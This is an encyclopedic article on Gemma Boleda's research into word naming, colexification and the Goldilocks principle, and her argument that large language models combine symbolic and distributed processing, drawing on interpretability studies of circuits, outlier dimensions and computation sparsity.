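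Gualdoni, Brochhagen and colleagues (2023), in *What's in a name?*, explained such differences by competition between names. Eleonora Gualdoni led this research as Boleda's doctoral student. The strength of the competition depends partly on how typical the object is. According to the AMORE report, people agree much more on a name when the object is a typical example of it, such as a duck on a lake with ducklings behind it. The Cognitive Science Society's *What makes a duck a duck?* describes two ducks from the dataset, one that people most often called "duck" and one that they more often called "bird". On this account, the woman in the first photograph presumably looks more like a typical tennis player than the woman in the second. An earlier study by the group, which Boleda listed in her ICREA report for 2022, found that word frequency also has an effect.

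ManyNames covers only part of what AMORE meant by reference, because its participants were labelling a picture, with no listener who had to find the right object. In the AMORE report, Boleda gave the example of a charity sale where helpers have sorted scarves into boxes by colour, so "the red box" can be a brown box full of red scarves. People could hardly produce a use like that when naming a single object outside a conversation.

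### The Goldilocks principle

In ManyNames, several words can name the same object. Boleda also studied the reverse, which linguists call colexification, where one word has several meanings. Spanish *dedo*, for example, means both "finger" and "toe", and at least 135 languages have a single word for the two. In *When do languages use the same word for different meanings?*, Brochhagen and Boleda (2022) tried to explain which meanings share a word across the world's languages.

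They expected two opposing pressures. A vocabulary is easier to learn if related meanings share words, but sharing causes misunderstandings when the meanings are alternatives in the same situation. "Left" and "right" are closely related, for example, but a language with one word for both would make it hard to give directions. The best candidates for sharing a word should therefore be related, but not too easy to confuse. Brochhagen and Boleda called this the Goldilocks principle, after the fairy-tale girl who wants everything "just right".

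Their data came from CLICS, the largest database of colexification. They took every usable case of two meanings sharing a word in some language and added an equal number of random cases where the meanings do not. This gave 203,056 data points covering 1,453 meanings and 1,259 languages.

To measure how related two meanings are, Brochhagen and Boleda used English and Dutch words as stand-ins. They combined the similarity of the word vectors with results from experiments in which people respond to one word with others that come to mind. In the English vectors, for example, "left" and "right" have a similarity of 0.57, "toe" and "finger" 0.47, and "toe" and "bird" 0.06. They then fitted a statistical model that could fit a curve as well as a straight line. The model also accounted for how often the same two meanings share a word in related and neighbouring languages.

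Two meanings were more likely to share a word the more closely related they were, but this trend stopped among the most closely related meanings. In the model, "Tuesday" and "Thursday" were less likely to share a word than "calf" and "cattle", although the two days are more closely related. The best estimate is that the likelihood falls for the most closely related meanings, but there are few data points in that range, and Brochhagen and Boleda accepted that it may only level off.

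A second analysis supports the idea that confusion is the reason. It compared 79 pairs of opposites with 70 part-whole pairs (toe and foot) and 155 pairs of a narrower and a broader category (calf and cattle). Opposites shared a word less often than either of the other groups, although more often than pairs with none of these relations. Yet opposites had the most similar vectors, with an average similarity of 0.59, compared with 0.46 and 0.42 for the other two groups. If only similarity mattered, opposites should have shared words most often. The groups are small, and there are exceptions. At least 40 languages have one word for both "lend" and "borrow".

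### Children's mistakes and language change

Small children also apply the words they know too broadly, for example by calling a ball "apple". In *From language development to language evolution*, published in *Science*, Brochhagen, Boleda and colleagues (2023) asked whether these mistakes follow the same patterns as the vocabularies of languages. They used 254 examples from English-speaking children, 22,379 cases of colexification (one word having several meanings) from 1,486 languages, and 1,792 historical changes from 516 languages, such as "mouse" coming to mean a computer device.

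For each of these three data sets, they trained a model to distinguish real pairs of meanings from random ones. The models could use four kinds of information: how alike two things look, how strongly people associate them, how close they are in a classification, and how similar the feelings they evoke are. The researchers then applied each model to the other two data sets, leaving out any pair that occurred in more than one.

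Accuracy was at most three percentage points lower than that of a model trained on the same kind of data, and 22 to 31 points above the baseline. The results held when the researchers removed all Indo-European languages from the test data. They concluded that children and adults draw on the same knowledge when they extend a word. They thought it unlikely that languages simply adopt children's mistakes.

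The test was fairly easy, however, because the wrong pairs were random. A model mainly had to separate related meanings from unrelated ones, and a good measure of relatedness should work for all three data sets. The models also left out confusability, the main subject of the 2022 paper. Brochhagen and colleagues suggested that confusability explains one difference between children's speech and the vocabularies of languages. Children sometimes say "baby" for an adult or "bus" for a train, but languages rarely have a single word for either pair, perhaps because context would seldom show which meaning was intended.

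Brochhagen has since extended the Goldilocks research to parts of words, as in "grandfather" and "grandmother". UPF's *Why do both birds and planes have wings?* (2026) reports on the study, which covers 1,995 languages. Boleda is not an author, but two of her junior colleagues are. She co-supervised Xixian Liao's doctorate and supervises Carmen Saldana's postdoctoral fellowship. One of the researchers explained in *Reuse what you can, differentiate what you must* that partial sharing is a compromise. Similar meanings that rarely occur in the same context, like "breast" and "suck", tend to share a whole word. Similar meanings that are easy to confuse, like "ankle" and "wrist", tend to share only part of a word.

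### Current role

Boleda was programme chair of CoNLL 2025, a conference on computational language learning. Her newest report to ICREA also lists an evening lecture, similar to a keynote, at the 2026 European Summer School in Logic, Language and Information (ESSLLI) in Bochum. Some of her recent joint papers, including work on the internal workings of language models, acknowledge ERC grant 101019291, which funded co-authors and is not hers. She supervises two doctoral students, E. Ürker and N. Graichen, whose grants run until November and December 2028.

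## What large language models show about language

By the time the AMORE grant ended in early 2023, Boleda's team had turned from building models to analysing existing ones. In February 2025 she posted a position paper on what large language models (LLMs) show about language, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025). It came out later that year in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a major conference in the field, with "distributed" instead of "continuous" in the title.

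Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether to take a symbolic or a distributed approach to language. Symbolic approaches describe language with discrete categories and rules, such as parts of speech and sentence diagrams, while distributed approaches use patterns of numbers, such as word vectors. Some researchers took the success of LLMs as a victory for the distributed side, and others dismissed it as engineering with no bearing on the question. Boleda argued that LLMs combine the two approaches. She reasoned that language is both regular and irregular, that neural networks can behave in both ways, and that networks trained on language do so.

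### Regular and irregular

English verbs have a past tense and prepositions don't, so "supported" is a word and "befored" is not. "A student are crossing the street" is wrong. Rules describe facts like these well, but exceptions are easy to find. Many speakers accept "a group of students are crossing the street", because a group consists of several people. Word meaning is even less regular, and no rule determines when to write "swift" rather than "fast".

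Boleda placed grammar towards the regular end and conceptual meaning towards the irregular end, but thought no area of language was purely regular or irregular. She counted reference as largely discrete. For example, at least two people are called Elizabeth Blackburn, a Nobel laureate and a judge in Florida, and the name can't refer to someone partway between them.

This step is the least controversial. Linguists mostly agree on the facts and disagree about which of them a theory should explain. Formal distributional semantics, which Boleda had worked on in Trento, was an attempt to cover both kinds of fact by combining logic with word vectors. In her view, these efforts had not yet produced a unified framework.

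### How a network can act like a switch

Neural networks contain non-linear functions that can behave almost like switches, although their use of continuous numbers seems to place them on the distributed side. Boleda's example of such a function is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number *x* into a number between 0 and 1.

An input of 0.5 gives 0.62 and an input of 1 gives 0.73, so in this range the output changes gradually with the input. Inputs of 8 and 9 give 0.9997 and 0.9999, so for large inputs the output is practically 1 and barely changes. For large negative inputs it is practically 0. Training adjusts the weights that determine a unit's inputs, so it can push the unit into either range.

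That only shows that networks have this ability, which researchers had demonstrated in toy networks long before LLMs. Boleda needed evidence that models trained on real language use it.

### Neurons, attention heads and circuits

Boleda looked in interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of networks, for what she calls "near-discrete" behaviour. Behaviour is near-discrete if a small part of the network causally handles a single piece of linguistic information in a way that people can interpret. Her examples come in three sizes, and most involve models now of historical interest, such as BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019).

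The smallest unit is the neuron, which combines many input numbers into one output number, its activation. In 2019 Anthony Bau and colleagues studied a translation system built on an older type of network than today's LLMs. It translated "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" into French with the past tense *a appuyé*. When the researchers changed the activation of one neuron at the word "supported", the system wrote the present tense *appuie* instead. Because they changed the neuron directly, the experiment shows that it influences tense and is not merely correlated with it.

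An attention head is a larger unit that moves information between words. For each word, it assigns weights to the available words and takes in information from each in proportion to its weight. One head in BERT links possessives to their nouns. In "its giant Renton, Wash., plant", it puts most of the weight for "its" on "plant". Another BERT head spreads its weight widely, with no clear pattern.

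A circuit is a group of connected units that carry out a task together. Kevin Wang and colleagues described one in the smallest version of GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Three kinds of attention head do most of the work:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on its position.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to stop later heads from attending to "John".
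3. Name mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

A person could write this procedure down as a rule. Boleda took it as evidence of near-discrete processing of grammar, and noted that other researchers had found the same circuit in a larger GPT-2 and parts of the circuit in use in a task about the colours of objects. But the rule concerns repeated names more than indirect objects. If Paul had given the drink, the procedure would have left both John and Mary as possible answers. A better example for grammar is a circuit in Gemma 2B, a later model, that makes verbs agree with their subjects in both English and Spanish.

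### Spare parts and units with several jobs

Boleda discussed two facts that count against her view. The first is that circuits can be redundant. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads, the circuit still worked to some extent because backup heads took over. The second is that most units have several functions, as about 90% of the attention heads did in one analysis of GPT-2. If each function involves many units and each unit has many functions, the representation is distributed by definition.

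She answered that the remaining 10% of heads each have a single function, although nothing forces them to specialise and sharing units would let the network represent more. This shows that some specialised units exist, but not that they account for much of what the network does.

She also cited the "universal" neurons that Wes Gurnee and colleagues described in 2024, which appear in separately trained versions of the same model. Most of them have a single function, and they play clear roles in circuits, such as deactivating attention heads. But a neuron with one function may share it with many others, so redundancy remains a problem for her.

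Boleda's definition of near-discreteness is also loose. She admitted that her account is, "ironically, fuzzy", and said that an initial definition with many examples was the best she could offer for now. The definition sets no limit on how small a "small part" must be, so it is hard to say what finding would count against the theory. She also suggested that the mix of the two modes may be one of the main reasons LLMs are so good at language. None of her examples tests this idea. Doing so would require comparing LLMs with models that lack one of the modes.

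By January 2026 she had added her own objection in the slides for a seminar talk, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2026). She pointed out that researchers typically take a classical notion such as agreement and check whether a model encodes it, and she wondered whether this was cherry-picking. This approach can miss discrete mechanisms that traditional grammar doesn't describe, and it can't show how common such mechanisms are. Her group had been working on both problems.

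### A mechanism for frequent words

Before an LLM predicts a token (a word or part of a word), its last layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called dimensions. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined these dimensions in eight models, using 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. They called a dimension an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% for at least half of the passages. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers.

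Pythia-12b, for example, has 36 outliers among 5,120 dimensions. Setting them to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, while removing the same number of random dimensions changed it by at most 0.1 points. Without the outliers, the model also predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. With only the outliers left, it predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the", and was right 4.7% of the time.

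The outliers therefore push the model towards very common words. This is a sensible default, since "the" and "a" alone were the right answer for 7.5% of the passages. When a rare word is needed, the other dimensions have to outweigh this push.

Five of the eight models worked like this. In two of the other three, removing the outliers hardly affected accuracy. Where the mechanism exists, it fits Boleda's definition well because it is small, has a causal effect and has a clear function. But that function is to favour frequent words, which is not what her theory had led her to expect. The favoured words are mostly grammatical ones like "the", "in" and "and", but the outliers promote them because they are common, regardless of the sentence's grammar.

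### How much of a model does the work?

The other question was how common near-discrete processing is. If it were typical, a small part of the model should be enough to predict any given word. Boleda's group tested this in two 2026 papers, with Corentin Kervadec as first author, and got very different results.

Both papers treat a model as a network of connections that carry information, for instance from one word to another through an attention head. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million connections when it reads 100 tokens. The researchers kept a subset of these connections, which they called a trace, set the rest to zero, and measured how much the predictions changed.

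The error is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 0.7, "her" 0.2 and "him" 0.1, and the trace gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the error is 0.2. An error of 0 means identical predictions, and 1 means no overlap.

*Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, January 2026) reported that computation in LLMs is generally dense. The error fell roughly in a straight line as the trace grew, so no small part accounted for most of the computation. The paper presented this as a challenge to symbolic interpretations of LLMs. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, May 2026) reported "pervasive sparsity", with about 0.1% of the connections enough to recover the most likely next token.

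| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | 10, with 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Test passages | about 20 words | about 40 words |
| Importance of a connection | size of the vector it carries | that size as a share of everything arriving at the same point |
| Connections kept | all those above a threshold | the most important available, up to a fixed number |
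| Trace sizes | 15 thresholds, from very sparse to very dense | 26 fixed sizes, from 0.001% to 80% |

The May paper does not cite the January one or explain the difference, so any explanation is an inference from the methods. The range of sizes may be part of the reason. The May study took many measurements below 1%, where the error drops steeply, and plotted sizes on a logarithmic scale. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the January paper, traces with 30% of the connections in OLMo2-7B recovered at most the top 20% of the probability, about enough for the most likely token. The same model was among the ten in the May paper, where 0.1% was enough. Longer passages have more connections, so any fixed number of them is a smaller share, but doubling the length only multiplies the total by about four.

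The new way of scoring connections is therefore probably the main reason. A small vector can matter a great deal if everything else arriving at the same point is even smaller, but a single threshold for the whole model would discard it. If this explanation is right, the January method kept many connections that the prediction didn't need. The May result is stronger evidence here, because finding a small trace that works proves that one exists, while failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

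The two papers' results agree more about the rest of the prediction. In the May paper, 1% of the connections recovered 40% to 60% of the total probability, and recovering more took far larger traces. In both papers, rare words needed more computation than common ones, and different models tended to need more computation for the same passages.

Even the May result gives the synthesis view only limited support. In a model with five million connections, 0.1% is still 5,000, and nobody has shown that they follow a rule people could interpret. The core is also largely the same from one passage to the next. It lies mostly in the early layers and seems to provide a rough guess, which later layers refine. Kervadec and colleagues linked small traces, like the outlier dimensions, to simple statistics such as word frequency. Boleda predicted more specifically that grammar needs small traces and conceptual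 meaning large ones, but in the January slides described that result as still to be determined and "not looking great!"

### What 337 articles say about syntax

Boleda also returned to the research her argument depended on. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), by Nora Graichen, Iria de Dios Flores and Boleda, surveys 337 articles. Transformers are the type of network behind today's LLMs. The paper was under review in January 2026.

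The review leaves little doubt that these models have learned a good deal of syntax. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence such as "Brett knew what many waiters find" to an ungrammatical one such as "Brett knew that many waiters find", the average score was 72%, against 50% for guessing. The models did better on formal phenomena such as agreement than on those that also involve meaning, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Of 140 articles on internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, although journals and conferences tend to favour positive findings.

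But the evidence is narrow, since 69% of the articles cover only English and 58% of the results come from BERT and its variants. More seriously for Boleda's argument, 81% of the methods are purely observational. Probing, a common example, trains a small classifier to read a property such as "plural" from a network's internal numbers. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Boleda's definition of near-discrete requires a causal role, so most of this research cannot show whether her theory is right. The reviewers listed this as an open topic.

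### The talks and a reply

In her January slides, Boleda set out the synthesis view and then asked, "nice story! does it hold up?" Under the heading "Where I am now", she wrote that LLMs sometimes use their near-symbolic power for frequency and not for grammar. She also wrote, "very tentatively", that she saw no evidence that such processing is pervasive, and she thought the field had a very partial view of how LLMs process syntax. The last slide repeats the talk's title with a question mark.

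Boleda mentions none of these doubts in her abstract for a keynote at the Leibniz MMS Days, *Why are Large Language Models so good at language?* (Boleda, 2026). She said she would present arguments and evidence that the models succeed because they "natively support" both regularity and messiness. The workshop, on mathematical modelling, was scheduled for 2 to 4 March in Frankfurt (Oder) (Ferrara, 2025). On 10 March she spoke in Zurich under the announced title *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language?* (Boleda, 2026). In the abstract for that talk, however, she calls the synthesis a "possibility" and mentions work by her group that "poses some challenges to this view".

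The confident abstract falls between two more doubtful talks, so its tone probably reflects a general audience more than a change of mind. All three talks came before the May paper, which removes one of her three reasons for doubt, the apparent lack of sparse processing, but does not affect the other two.

*Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026), a commentary from outside Boleda's group, responded to an article by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald that presented language models as support for theories in which grammar emerges from the statistics of usage. McCoy replied that the models are equally compatible with theories based on formal structure, and cited Boleda's position paper once, for the idea of combining the strengths of both traditions.

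McCoy and colleagues first trained a network on many artificial languages that followed a formal theory of syllables. The network could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. This shows that researchers can build formal structure into a network. Boleda makes a different claim, that ordinary training on text produces such structure. McCoy left open whether existing models have it.
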